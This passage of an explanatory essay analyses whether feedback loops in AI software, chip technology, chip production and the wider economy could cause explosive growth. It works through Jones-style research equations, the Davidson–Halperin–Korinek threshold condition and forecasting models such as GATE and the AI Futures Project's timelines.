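If r for software instead falls below 1, better algorithms alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, though progress could stay fast for years and the hardware loops can still accelerate. Forethought starts from evidence that r for chip technology was recently about 5, counting all research inputs. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, the figure for thinking alone is about 3. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI systems, which might double that figure to 6. Forethought then lowers its estimate to about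 4 because the easiest discoveries are made first, and somewhat further to allow for physical limits, though several of these adjustments are little more than guesses.

Software progress would still be useful even if its returns were weak. Forethought adds the r values of loops that run at the same time, so software with an r of 0.5 would help the chip loops reach the threshold. Kremer's loop could also continue, because a growing economy can pay for more machines and more research. Davidson and colleagues include such an economic loop in their model and find that it can help offset diminishing returns.

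The argument from rising intelligence is harder to judge in this case because most estimates of r measure efficiency, so a low value does not directly show that AI systems will stop becoming more intelligent. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model in which faster gains in capability cannot make up for slow gains in efficiency. If AI becomes able to do more research tasks but the hardware stays the same, each task gets a smaller share of the compute. An intelligence explosion would then require more hardware, or machines so much better at research that they raised the returns to research.

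The third possibility is that AI never matches the best human researchers. In that case, Good's and Chalmers's arguments fail, because both require machines that surpass the most intelligent people. Yudkowsky's version can start with a less capable machine, but it still cannot reach its conclusion.

The software argument might still hold. *Efficiency vs Capability* points out that Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another.

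The result depends on whether the share of tasks that AI cannot do keeps shrinking. If people must always do a tenth of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most about 370 times what people would achieve alone, given the paper's assumption about how well tasks can substitute for one another. Research output could not keep growing, and rising difficulty would eventually slow progress. If the human share instead keeps shrinking towards zero, an explosion remains possible even if AI never takes over every task. The share has to shrink fast enough, and AI systems have to become efficient fast enough at the tasks they can do. Both conditions hold in 49% of the paper's simulations. The software argument can therefore hold without AI that equals the best researchers at everything, but only if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking.

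The chip technology loop depends on the remaining human tasks in much the same way. The chip production loop still works, because factory robots do not have to be brilliant scientists. Economic growth could also accelerate without machines that are brilliant scientists. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone. Kremer's loop could restart even with machines that only match average inventors, if progress does not depend on a few exceptional people.

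### Why shared premises change the odds

Several arguments for the same conclusion are more convincing than one only to the extent that they can fail separately. Forethought's probabilities can show how much this matters. Forethought gives software about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, chip technology about 65%, and chip production about 80%.

The software figure is the lowest because the estimates of r lie on both sides of the threshold. Forethought cites a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

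If the three loops succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 3.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 96.5%.

The three loops share some premises. Forethought points out that greater intelligence may not help research much if people are already close to other limits, such as the time experiments take. This would weaken all three loops. Extra compute might also fail to produce extra intelligence, which would weaken both chip loops.

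Suppose that all three loops need one common premise, for instance that greater intelligence continues to speed up research. Let the probability of this premise be 85%, a number invented for illustration. To keep Forethought's separate figures unchanged, the loops must succeed more often when the premise is true. Their chances become 0.50/0.85, 0.65/0.85 and 0.80/0.85, or about 59%, 76% and 94%. If the loops are otherwise independent, at least one succeeds with probability

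0.85 × (1 − 0.412 × 0.235 × 0.059) ≈ 0.845

or about 84.5%.

| Outcome | Independent loops | Loops with the invented common premise |
|---|---|---|
| At least one loop succeeds | 96.5% | 84.5% |
| All three succeed | 26% | 36% |
| None succeeds | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Chip production succeeds, given that software has failed | 80% | 66% |

The common premise makes complete failure more than four times as likely, and it also raises the chance that all three loops succeed. This fits Forethought's remark that correlation makes both extremes more plausible. The common premise also means that evidence about one loop affects the others. If the software loop failed, the common premise would look less likely, so confidence in chip production should fall even without any tests of a robot factory.

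In this example, the probability of the common premise must be at least 80%, because the production loop depends on it and succeeds 80% of the time. If the probability were exactly 80%, the other two loops would add nothing to the chance of at least one success. Shared premises of this kind can therefore put the total anywhere between 80% and 96.5% without changing any of Forethought's three figures.

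Forethought estimates about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the figures would be 82.5% and 96.5%. The lower estimates are consistent with shared premises, but they do not show how strong the dependence is. Loops that are too weak on their own may succeed in combination, which would offset some of the reduction from a common point of failure.

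All these probabilities apply only once AI has automated the work of improving AI. If the chance of such automation were, say, 70%, Forethought's 90% would become 63%, before accounting for regulation and other human obstacles.

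## A single model with several feedback loops

Forethought reached its odds for the three loops by verbal argument, drawing on unpublished mathematics by the economists Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The two then wrote a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper with Tom Davidson of Forethought and Anton Korinek, who has since joined the Anthropic Institute. The paper combines software, chips, general technology and the wider economy in one model. In this model, each loop adds a term to a sum, and growth becomes explosive if the sum is above 1. Several loops can therefore cause explosive growth together even when none of them could alone.

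### Two technologies that help each other

Suppose first that a fixed number of people do research on one technology, A. Jones's equation then reduces to

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β)

where θ now includes the constant research effort. Any β above zero then keeps growth slower than exponential. At β = 0.2, for example, the technology eventually grows as the fifth power of time.

A second technology can prevent the slowdown. Better chips let software researchers run larger experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Let S be software efficiency and H the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. Then

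(1/S) · dS/dt = θ_S · S^(−β_S) · H^(φ_S)

(1/H) · dH/dt = θ_H · H^(−β_H) · S^(φ_H)

The exponent φ_S (phi) is the strength of the spillover from hardware into software research, and φ_H is the strength of the spillover from software into hardware research.

Suppose hardware doubles. Software research speeds up by a factor of 2 to the power φ_S, so software can double φ_S/β_S times before its progress slows to the old pace. The better software speeds up chip research, and hardware can double (φ_S/β_S) · (φ_H/β_H) times before chip progress also slows to its old pace. If this product is above 1, one doubling of hardware leads to more than one further doubling, and both growth rates keep rising. The condition for explosive growth is therefore

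β_S · β_H < φ_S · φ_H

With β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2, the left side is 0.2. Two spillovers of 0.5 are enough, because their product of 0.25 is greater than 0.2, but two spillovers of 0.4 are not, because their product is only 0.16. A strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, but there is no loop if either is zero.

### Output reinvested in machines

The economy contains another loop. Better technology raises output, part of the output pays for machines, and the machines help to produce both goods and ideas. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled this loop before Davidson and colleagues did. One of the two Joneses is Charles Jones, whose research equation their model uses. In a slightly simplified form, it is

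Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

dK/dt = s · Y − δ · K

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · K^(f_A) · A^(−β)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines and other capital, and L is a fixed number of workers. People invest a fraction s of output, and capital wears out at the rate δ. Machines perform a share a of the tasks in production and a share f_A of the tasks in research. Growth explodes if

f_A / [(1 − a) · β] > 1

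A doubling of technology supports 1/(1 − a) doublings of capital, because the extra output pays for machines that produce still more output. A doubling of capital supports f_A/β doublings of technology. The left side of the condition is the product of these two numbers. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, calls this product the system's "loop gain". If machines perform half of the tasks in production and half in research, and β is also a half, the gain is 2, so a mathematical singularity does not require complete automation.

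The condition was right, but the proof that Aghion and colleagues gave for it contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected. Jones suspected that a simpler proof existed and got one from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. Its key step is to replace K and A with new variables that absorb the diminishing returns, u = K^(1−a) and v = A^β. Without wear, the equations for capital and technology become

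du/dt = c₁ · v^n

dv/dt = c₂ · u^m

where c₁ and c₂ are constants, n = 1/β and m = f_A/(1 − a), so that m · n is the loop gain. Dividing one equation by the other, as with Solomonoff's pair, shows that u^(m+1) eventually rises in proportion to v^(n+1). Putting this back into the second equation gives the growth equation for v, with the exponent

p = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

This is above 1 exactly when m · n is above 1. In the example with three halves, n is 2, m is 1 and p is 1.5. Wear does not change the threshold, because it removes a fixed percentage of capital each year, while the feedback adds a growing percentage.

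Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy in which machines do all the production work but technology improves at a steady rate for other reasons. Output is then A · K, and its growth rate rises exponentially along with A. Growth is superexponential but stays finite at every date, as in Kurzweil's law.

People might respond to such growth by saving less, which would weaken the loop. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, calculate that under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to stop superexponential growth. The fixed supply of land is a more serious obstacle. If land accounts for 5% of output, growth would be only exponential even if production were fully automated and technology improved steadily. The growth rate would still be more than ten times what it was before automation,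 because the share of output that depends on inputs people cannot make more of would fall from about two-thirds to 5%.

The present boom in chips comes mostly from companies spending a larger share of world output on them, not from this loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. World output grows by a few percent a year, too slowly to account for most of that increase. The share spent on chips cannot rise forever. In the economic loop, AI raises output itself, so even a constant share buys more and more machines.

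### How automation connects the loops

Kremer's loop between people and ideas weakened when rising incomes stopped bringing more children. Automation can restore the link because output can buy more machine labour. Let M be the amount of machine labour, in the sense of work that AI systems can do. It depends on the efficiency of the software, the computing power a dollar buys and the stock of machines:

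M = S · H · K

Let f_S be the automation share in software research. If L people also work there, total research effort is

E_S = L^(1−f_S) · M^(f_S)

With this form, 1% more machine labour always raises research effort by f_S percent. If f_S is zero, machine labour has no effect on research, however plentiful it becomes.

This gives the spillovers between software and hardware a definite size. Better hardware increases the machine workforce in software research, so φ_S equals λ_S · f_S. Better software increases the same workforce, which offsets part of the growing difficulty of software research and lowers β_S by the same amount. The corresponding changes in hardware research turn the condition for two technologies into

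(β_S − λ_S · f_S) · (β_H − λ_H · f_H) < λ_S · f_S · λ_H · f_H

Multiplying out the left side, cancelling the last term and dividing by β_S · β_H leaves

f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

where r_S and r_H are the returns to research, λ/β, in software and hardware. The two technologies had to satisfy a condition on a product, but once the same machine labour works in both, their contributions simply add up.

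The full condition includes general technology and the reinvestment of output:

f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1 − α) > 1

The symbols are:

- f_Y: the automation share in the production of goods and services.
- f_S, f_H and f_A: the automation shares in research on software, on hardware and on all other technology.
- r_S, r_H and r_A: the returns to research in those three areas.
- α: capital's share of income before AI takes over any of labour's tasks, so that 1 − α is labour's share.

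To see where the terms come from, suppose machine labour rises by 1%. Effort in software research rises by f_S percent, which supports f_S · r_S percent better software without any slowdown in progress. The same reasoning gives f_H · r_H percent for hardware. In the rest of the economy, technology improves by f_A · r_A percent, and reinvestment turns this into f_A · r_A/(1 − α) percent more capital. Machine labour also does part of the production work directly, which raises output by (1 − α) · f_Y percent and, through reinvestment, capital by f_Y percent.

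Since M is the product of S, H and K, the percentages add up to the next increase in machine labour. If they add up to more than 1%, each round is larger than the one before. Davidson and colleagues put this condition in economic terms, saying that growth explodes if a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

The two models are consistent where they overlap. Without the software and hardware terms, the condition becomes f_Y + f_A · r_A/(1 − α) > 1. This is the same as Aghion and colleagues' condition, except that the machines' share of production is split into old capital and newly automated work.

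### Returns to research in different sectors

Whether growth explodes depends only on the automation shares, labour's share of income and the three values of r. Most of the evidence on r outside software comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares the growth rates of various technologies with the amount of research behind them. If research effort rises but a technology keeps growing at the same rate, each researcher is contributing less, and the speed of that decline gives β.

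The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* lists β for several sectors. The last column uses λ = 1, so r = 1/β. The ranges for crops reflect two measures of research effort, and those for companies reflect four measures of growth, such as sales and employment.

| Sector | Period | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
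| Corn | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Listed companies | three decades | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.56 to 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, with each chip researcher's contribution to the growth rate halving every ten years. But chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by only about 7% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Research productivity fell quickly because companies were adding researchers quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was growing so fast that the extra research was worth its rising cost.

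Davidson and colleagues use r_H = 5 for hardware and r_S = 1 for software. For general technology they use the 2020 estimate of β, which is 3.1, so r_A is about 0.32. Dividing by a labour share of about 0.6 gives 0.53. The condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5 · f_H + 0.53 · f_A > 1

Hardware research therefore matters far more than its small share of the economy suggests. Automating 1% of the tasks in hardware research contributes as much to the total as automating 5% of the tasks in all production of goods and services. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts this ratio at about ten to one, but the weights in the working paper make it five to one. The ratio between hardware research and general research is closer to ten to one, at 5/0.53, or 9.4.

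General research has the smallest weight. Automating all of it would bring the total to only 0.53, so machines would also have to take over 47% of production tasks for growth to explode. The model of Aghion and colleagues can produce an explosion in principle, but with these returns it needs very extensive automation. The newer model has a lower threshold mainly because it treats chips as a separate technology with unusually high returns.

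### Three cases

If all four automation shares equal f, the total is 7.53 · f, and growth explodes once f is above 1/7.53, or 13.3%. Davidson and colleagues round this to 13%. Hardware contributes 5/7.53, or 66%, of the total.

Growth speeds up considerably before the threshold. If the human workforce grows at a steady rate, equal automation multiplies the long-run growth rate of output by (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f). The multiplier is 1.5 at f = 5%, 3.6 at 10% and 9 at 12%. At 8% it is 2.3, close to the doubling that Davidson and colleagues report. Most of the effect comes from the last few percentage points, so extrapolating from the first 5% would badly underestimate the effect of the next 5%.

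If software research is fully automated and nothing else is (f_S = 1 and the other shares are zero), the total is exactly 1, which only just reaches the threshold. With a fixed stock of compute, software would grow exponentially at a constant growth rate. If people kept adding compute at a steady rate, software's growth rate would rise with the amount of compute, but software would stay finite at every date.

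**Software research plus 5% elsewhere.** With f_S = 1 and the other shares at 5%, the total is

1 + 0.05 · (1 + 5 + 0.53) = 1.33

Growth explodes in this case, although 5% automation in every sector would give a total of only 0.38. Hardware research accounts for 0.25 of the 0.33 that the other sectors contribute. The explosion therefore comes mostly from the software loop and a small part of the chip technology loop, and the wider economy adds little.

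The second case depends entirely on r_S, which Davidson and colleagues set at the threshold. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, and Erdil and colleagues estimate 0.83 for chess.

| | r_S = 0.83 | r_S = 1 | r_S = 1.2 | r_S = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total with full automation of software research alone | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Automation share at which software alone reaches 1 | impossible | 100% | 83% | 53% |
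| Total with full software automation and 5% elsewhere | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.53 | 2.23 |
| Equal automation share at which the total reaches 1 | 13.6% | 13.3% | 12.9% | 11.9% |

At 1.2, software can explode alone even if people still do up to a sixth of the research. At 1.9, people can do almost half. At 0.83, even full automation of software research is not enough, but automating 2.6% of each of the other sectors as well brings the total to the required 1.

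The threshold for equal automation hardly changes across the table, so much of the debate about software returns matters less for the combined model than for the software argument alone. The value of r_S determines whether one company could set off an explosion with the chips it already has, but it has much less influence on whether the whole economy could enter one.

### How soon growth explodes

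The condition does not specify when a singularity would occur, so Davidson and colleagues simulated the model from starting values based on recent trends in AI. With full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, the simulation reaches a mathematical singularity in about 6 years. With 15% automation everywhere it takes 16 years, and with 20% it takes 9. The main text of the working paper swaps the last two times, but the order given here, from the chart's caption, makes more sense because more automation should not lengthen the time to a singularity.

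These periods start when the automation is in place. Davidson and colleagues caution that the six-year figure is a back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks. They also point out that if the total is only slightly above 1, the singularity may be many decades away. An economy could therefore pass the threshold without anyone noticing for some time.

A higher total does not always mean an earlier date. With 20% automation in every part of the system, the total is 1.51 and the process takes 9 years, while full software automation with 5% elsewhere gives a total of 1.33 and takes 6 years. This is probably because software already improves faster than the rest of the system (the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year), so fully automating software research gives the largest boost to the part that responds most quickly. Policymakers who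 watched only the economy-wide level of automation could overlook the faster scenario.

### Fixed shares and easy substitution

The simulations hold the automation shares constant, so they show what happens after AI has taken over a certain part of the work. The model does not predict when AI will get that far. If the shares rise gradually, growth first increases at a manageable pace and becomes explosive only after the total passes 1.

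Growth would probably push the shares up. Trammell and Korinek explain that wages rise with output, so a machine that can do a job at any cost will eventually be cheaper than a person. More capable AI would also be able to do more tasks. A model with constant shares leaves out both effects, so it may understate the acceleration.

Davidson and colleagues describe the shares as observable. This is plausible for labour's share of income, which appears in national accounts, but an automation share is harder to measure because it requires a list of tasks and a weight for each one. AI already writes most of the code at AI companies, but this does not mean that f_S is above 50%. Software research also includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and if those tasks have most of the weight, f_S could still be small.

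The formula for research effort also assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. This means that extra machine labour in the automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of people in the others, though it may take a great deal of it. If machines perform 13% of the tasks, doubling research effort requires about 200 times as much machine labour, because 2 to the power 1/0.13 is about 207. A real laboratory might get nothing from the last hundredfold increase if its human staff were already fully occupied. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this. They extend the model to include tasks that are harder to replace and find that explosive growth remains possible if automation advances fast enough.

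The 13% threshold is more exposed to this problem than the case of full software automation. At that threshold, people still do 87% of the work in every sector, so the argument relies on substitution everywhere. When machines do all of software research, there are no human tasks left in it for them to compensate for.

### Delays and incentives

The equations allow every improvement to speed up the next one immediately. A new algorithm may come close to this, but a new chip design does not. If there is a minimum generation time, as Ord considers, the threshold can still be used to test whether growth accelerates, but the simulated dates are too early.

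The model also requires companies to keep paying for research as growth speeds up. Aghion and colleagues describe how this could fail. A company invests in an invention because it expects to profit until a better one replaces it. Suppose machines complete the first stage of each invention almost instantly, but people still have to complete the second. If each invention is replaced almost immediately, the profit from it falls towards zero, companies stop paying people to do the second stage, and growth slows. The argument applies only while some human research remains necessary, and public funding could in principle replace the lost incentive.

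### The weight on hardware

The low threshold depends most on the value r_H = 5, which comes from one industry over about four decades. Bloom and colleagues obtain it by dividing one growth rate by another, the same shortcut that overstated r almost threefold for the chess engine Stockfish. The calculation also attributes all of the improvement in chips to research, including the part that came from other inputs such as expensive equipment. Forethought's estimate for human thinking alone is about 3, before its later adjustments.

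| r_H | Equal automation share at which the total reaches 1 | Total with full software automation and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5, the historical figure | 13% | 1.33 |
| 3, for human thinking alone | 18% | 1.23 |
| 1.7, a third of the historical figure | 24% | 1.16 |
| 0, if chips stop improving | 40% | 1.08 |

The returns could also change when AI does the research. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas become harder to find. First, researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute, which may be much less of a problem for an AI that can absorb an entire field. Second, the easiest discoveries come first. AI would face this problem too, because a better researcher does not change which discoveries remain. The historical figures combine the two effects, so they do not show how much β would fall.

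Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions whether an explosion can be inferred from past growth rates. The inference assumes that a sudden, enormous increase in the number of researchers would have the same kind of effect as the gradual increases of the past. If many more researchers working in parallel mostly duplicate one another's work, λ falls, and r falls with it. This could affect every research term in the condition, especially the large hardware term.

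The 13% threshold is therefore much less certain than the claim that the loops reinforce one another. It roughly triples if chips stop improving. With full software automation and 5% elsewhere, the total is less sensitive to hardware and stays above 1 in every row of the table, though only slightly in the last. If chips stopped improving and r_S were 0.83, as for Stockfish, the total would be 0.91 and growth would not explode.

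## How other combined models differ

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derived a condition for explosive growth that takes the automation shares as given, so it doesn't predict when enough work will be automated to meet it. Other models that combine hardware, software and automation are meant to forecast that date or to measure how strong the feedback is today. Most of them use "effective compute", which is the physical compute used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software.

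Their forerunner is a compute-centric model that Davidson published in 2023, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project summarises in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Davidson used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the effective compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the tasks people do. The model splits hardware and software research into many tasks and includes an estimate of how much less effective compute would be enough to automate 20% of them. As effective compute grows, machines take over more tasks, research speeds up, and effective compute grows faster still.

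With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Changing only the inputs therefore moved the forecast by about a decade.

### GATE and the choice to invest

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) places a similar account of automation inside a model of the whole economy. An imaginary planner who knows the future divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, aiming to maximise the value of present and future consumption. The model therefore calculates investment, which rises when AI is about to become more useful.

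The next step converts money into effective compute. In early 2025, one of NVIDIA's leading AI chips cost about $30,000 and could perform about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁸ operations a year. Buying chips on a world scale costs more per unit, because the supply chain cannot expand quickly. Hardware research improves only the chips the planner buys afterwards, while better software immediately makes every installed chip more productive.

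The planner then divides effective compute between training AI and running it. A larger training run lets AI do new kinds of tasks, while more compute for running AI adds digital workers for the tasks it can already do. Using more computation on each task can partly replace training. In one example, using 100 times as much has the same effect as a training run ten times as large. This works only within a few factors of ten, so a small system cannot do the hardest tasks however long it runs.

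Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Users choose whether displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. Research follows Jones's equation, with effort measured by spending and separate values of λ and β for hardware and software. Progress slows as each technology nears its physical limits.

*GATE* calculates how investment, compute, automation and output change over time. It takes as given the returns to research, the physical limits, how easily one task can substitute for another, and the effective compute that full automation requires. It leaves out data shortages and any productivity growth unrelated to AI.

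With median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. This date depends most directly on how much effective compute full automation requires, which nobody can observe in advance. It also depends on the planner's foresight. Real investors do not know whether AI will pay off, and they ignore benefits of research that go to other people. Epoch AI offers optional versions of the model that address these two problems, and both tend to reduce investment. The standard version probably has the economy investing more and sooner than real companies would.

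### The AI Futures Project's model of a research company

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, does not model the decision to invest. Its forecasters supply the future growth of compute and human staff themselves. They leave out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and some of them adjust their final forecasts by hand to allow for these. In return, the model describes the work inside an AI company in much more detail:

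1. Effective compute determines capability. The forecasters measure this on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score. Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.
2. Capability determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which follows an S-shaped curve. Tasks replace one another poorly, so a few difficult ones can hold back the whole project.
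3. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. "Research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one. AI's taste also improves with effective compute.
5. The number of experiments multiplied by taste gives research effort, which raises software efficiency through Jones's equation.

Once AI does all the coding, further gains in coding matter less and less, because the supply of compute for experiments limits the project. Taste then becomes the main source of acceleration. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by 2 to the power m. With compute fixed and taste the only thing that improves, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to

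S^(m−β)

Growth accelerates if m is above β. The earlier condition for a software intelligence explosion was similar, requiring λ to be above β, but λ measures the benefit of more researchers, while m measures the benefit of better judgement. With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in December 2025, m had a 38% chance of exceeding β.

The model also needs a date for the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated this date from three trends: the length of the tasks AI can complete, company revenue, and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). The three methods gave similar dates.

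A simple version of the uplift method shows how the date depends on its inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and assumed that the automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The amount above 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until about May 2028. If current uplift is instead 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered a rough lower bound, reaching 20 takes almost 45 months, until spring 2030.

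In August, the AI Futures Project also began to simulate training runs, because a company has to train a new system before it can benefit from many software improvements. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in its simulations.

### The November 2026 forecast

The latest version followed a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

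They kept the model and its parameter ranges but used only the simulations that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning systems that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI, is February 2027. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because runs that match only the November figure typically rise faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

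Simpler extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues conclude that it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also estimates a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

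The filtered date is most sensitive to the 1.7-fold estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up, from all causes, were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Filtering also keeps only a small share of the simulations from a model that had just predicted poorly. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may match the observed speed-up for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for the source of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

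Other commentators disagree with the forecast to different degrees. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems at OpenAI and Google complete much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply.

### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

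Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, do not forecast a date. They ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. In their core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

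r · u · c > 1

Here r is the returns to research, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

They estimate r by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the compute for experiments, which gives r = 1. To estimate c, they assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as the same proportional increase in training compute. Data on past AI systems then give c = 6.5. The loop therefore requires u to be above 1/6.5, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

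The evidence on u is much weaker. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. However, the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

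The conclusion also depends on r. Besides the estimate that efficiency triples each year, the paper lists a tenfold estimate that covers every stage of AI development. With research effort still tripling, r would then be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would lower r.

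A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% per point, the product r · u · c is roughly 0.6. An improvement from outside the loop, such as a larger human staff, then leads to a second improvement 0.6 times as large as the first, a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot yet sustain itself.

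This calculation excludes investment. A fuller version of the model includes loops in which AI raises revenue or economic output, which pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the condition for this version, partly because these loops are slower and partly because the estimate would require five more quantities, some of which have hardly been measured.

They also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while the economy hardly changed, although discoveries in narrow fields might later spread.

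Even algorithms could improve quickly for only a short time. Suppose that training consists of two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI improves that process until it needs almost no compute, overall efficiency roughly doubles, and then progress stalls until the other process improves.

Researchers have also expressed the threshold in terms of a recursive reproduction number, similar to the number of people each infected person infects in an epidemic. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and the threshold is 1, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. If companies share improvements, the whole field can be above 1 even when every company is below it.

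### Why the dates differ

Two models can both predict accelerating growth but give dates years apart. Whether growth accelerates depends on how feedback compares with rising difficulty, while the date also depends on the pace and on how much progress remains. In Jones's equation, doubling the constant θ halves the time to reach any given level of efficiency but doesn't change the threshold for acceleration.

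The distance to full automation matters just as much. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown roughly 13.5-fold a year. At that pace, two models whose requirements for full automation differ by a factor of 1,000 give dates about 2.7 years apart. If training compute stopped growing but efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the gap would be 6.3 years. Feedback would shorten both gaps, but the models also differ on how soon it becomes strong.

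The forecasts disagree partly because they date different events. GATE's 2034 is for AI that can do all tasks, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 is for AI that can replace human AI researchers. GATE is also 20 months older. The AI Futures Project and Cunningham and colleagues are closer than they appear, because one of the extrapolations in Lifland and colleagues uses much the same quantity as u. That extrapolation assumes that the benefit of each ECI point keeps rising, and it predicts a superhuman AI researcher in July or December 2027.

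How far growth goes depends on limits that may not affect its early pace. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that caps on electric power, cooling and memory bandwidth can rule out a mathematical singularity even where feedback is strong.

| Model | Does growth accelerate? | When? | How far does it go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Yes, as machines take over research tasks | AGI in 2040 with the original settings, or in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data | The forecast runs to the automation of all tasks |
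| GATE, March 2025 | It can, depending on the settings for research, investment and automation | AGI in 2034 with median settings | Up to physical limits on chips, algorithms and heat |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Yes, AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold, but the loop may fade later without more compute | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | To the limits of intelligence in some simulations, while others stall until compute grows |
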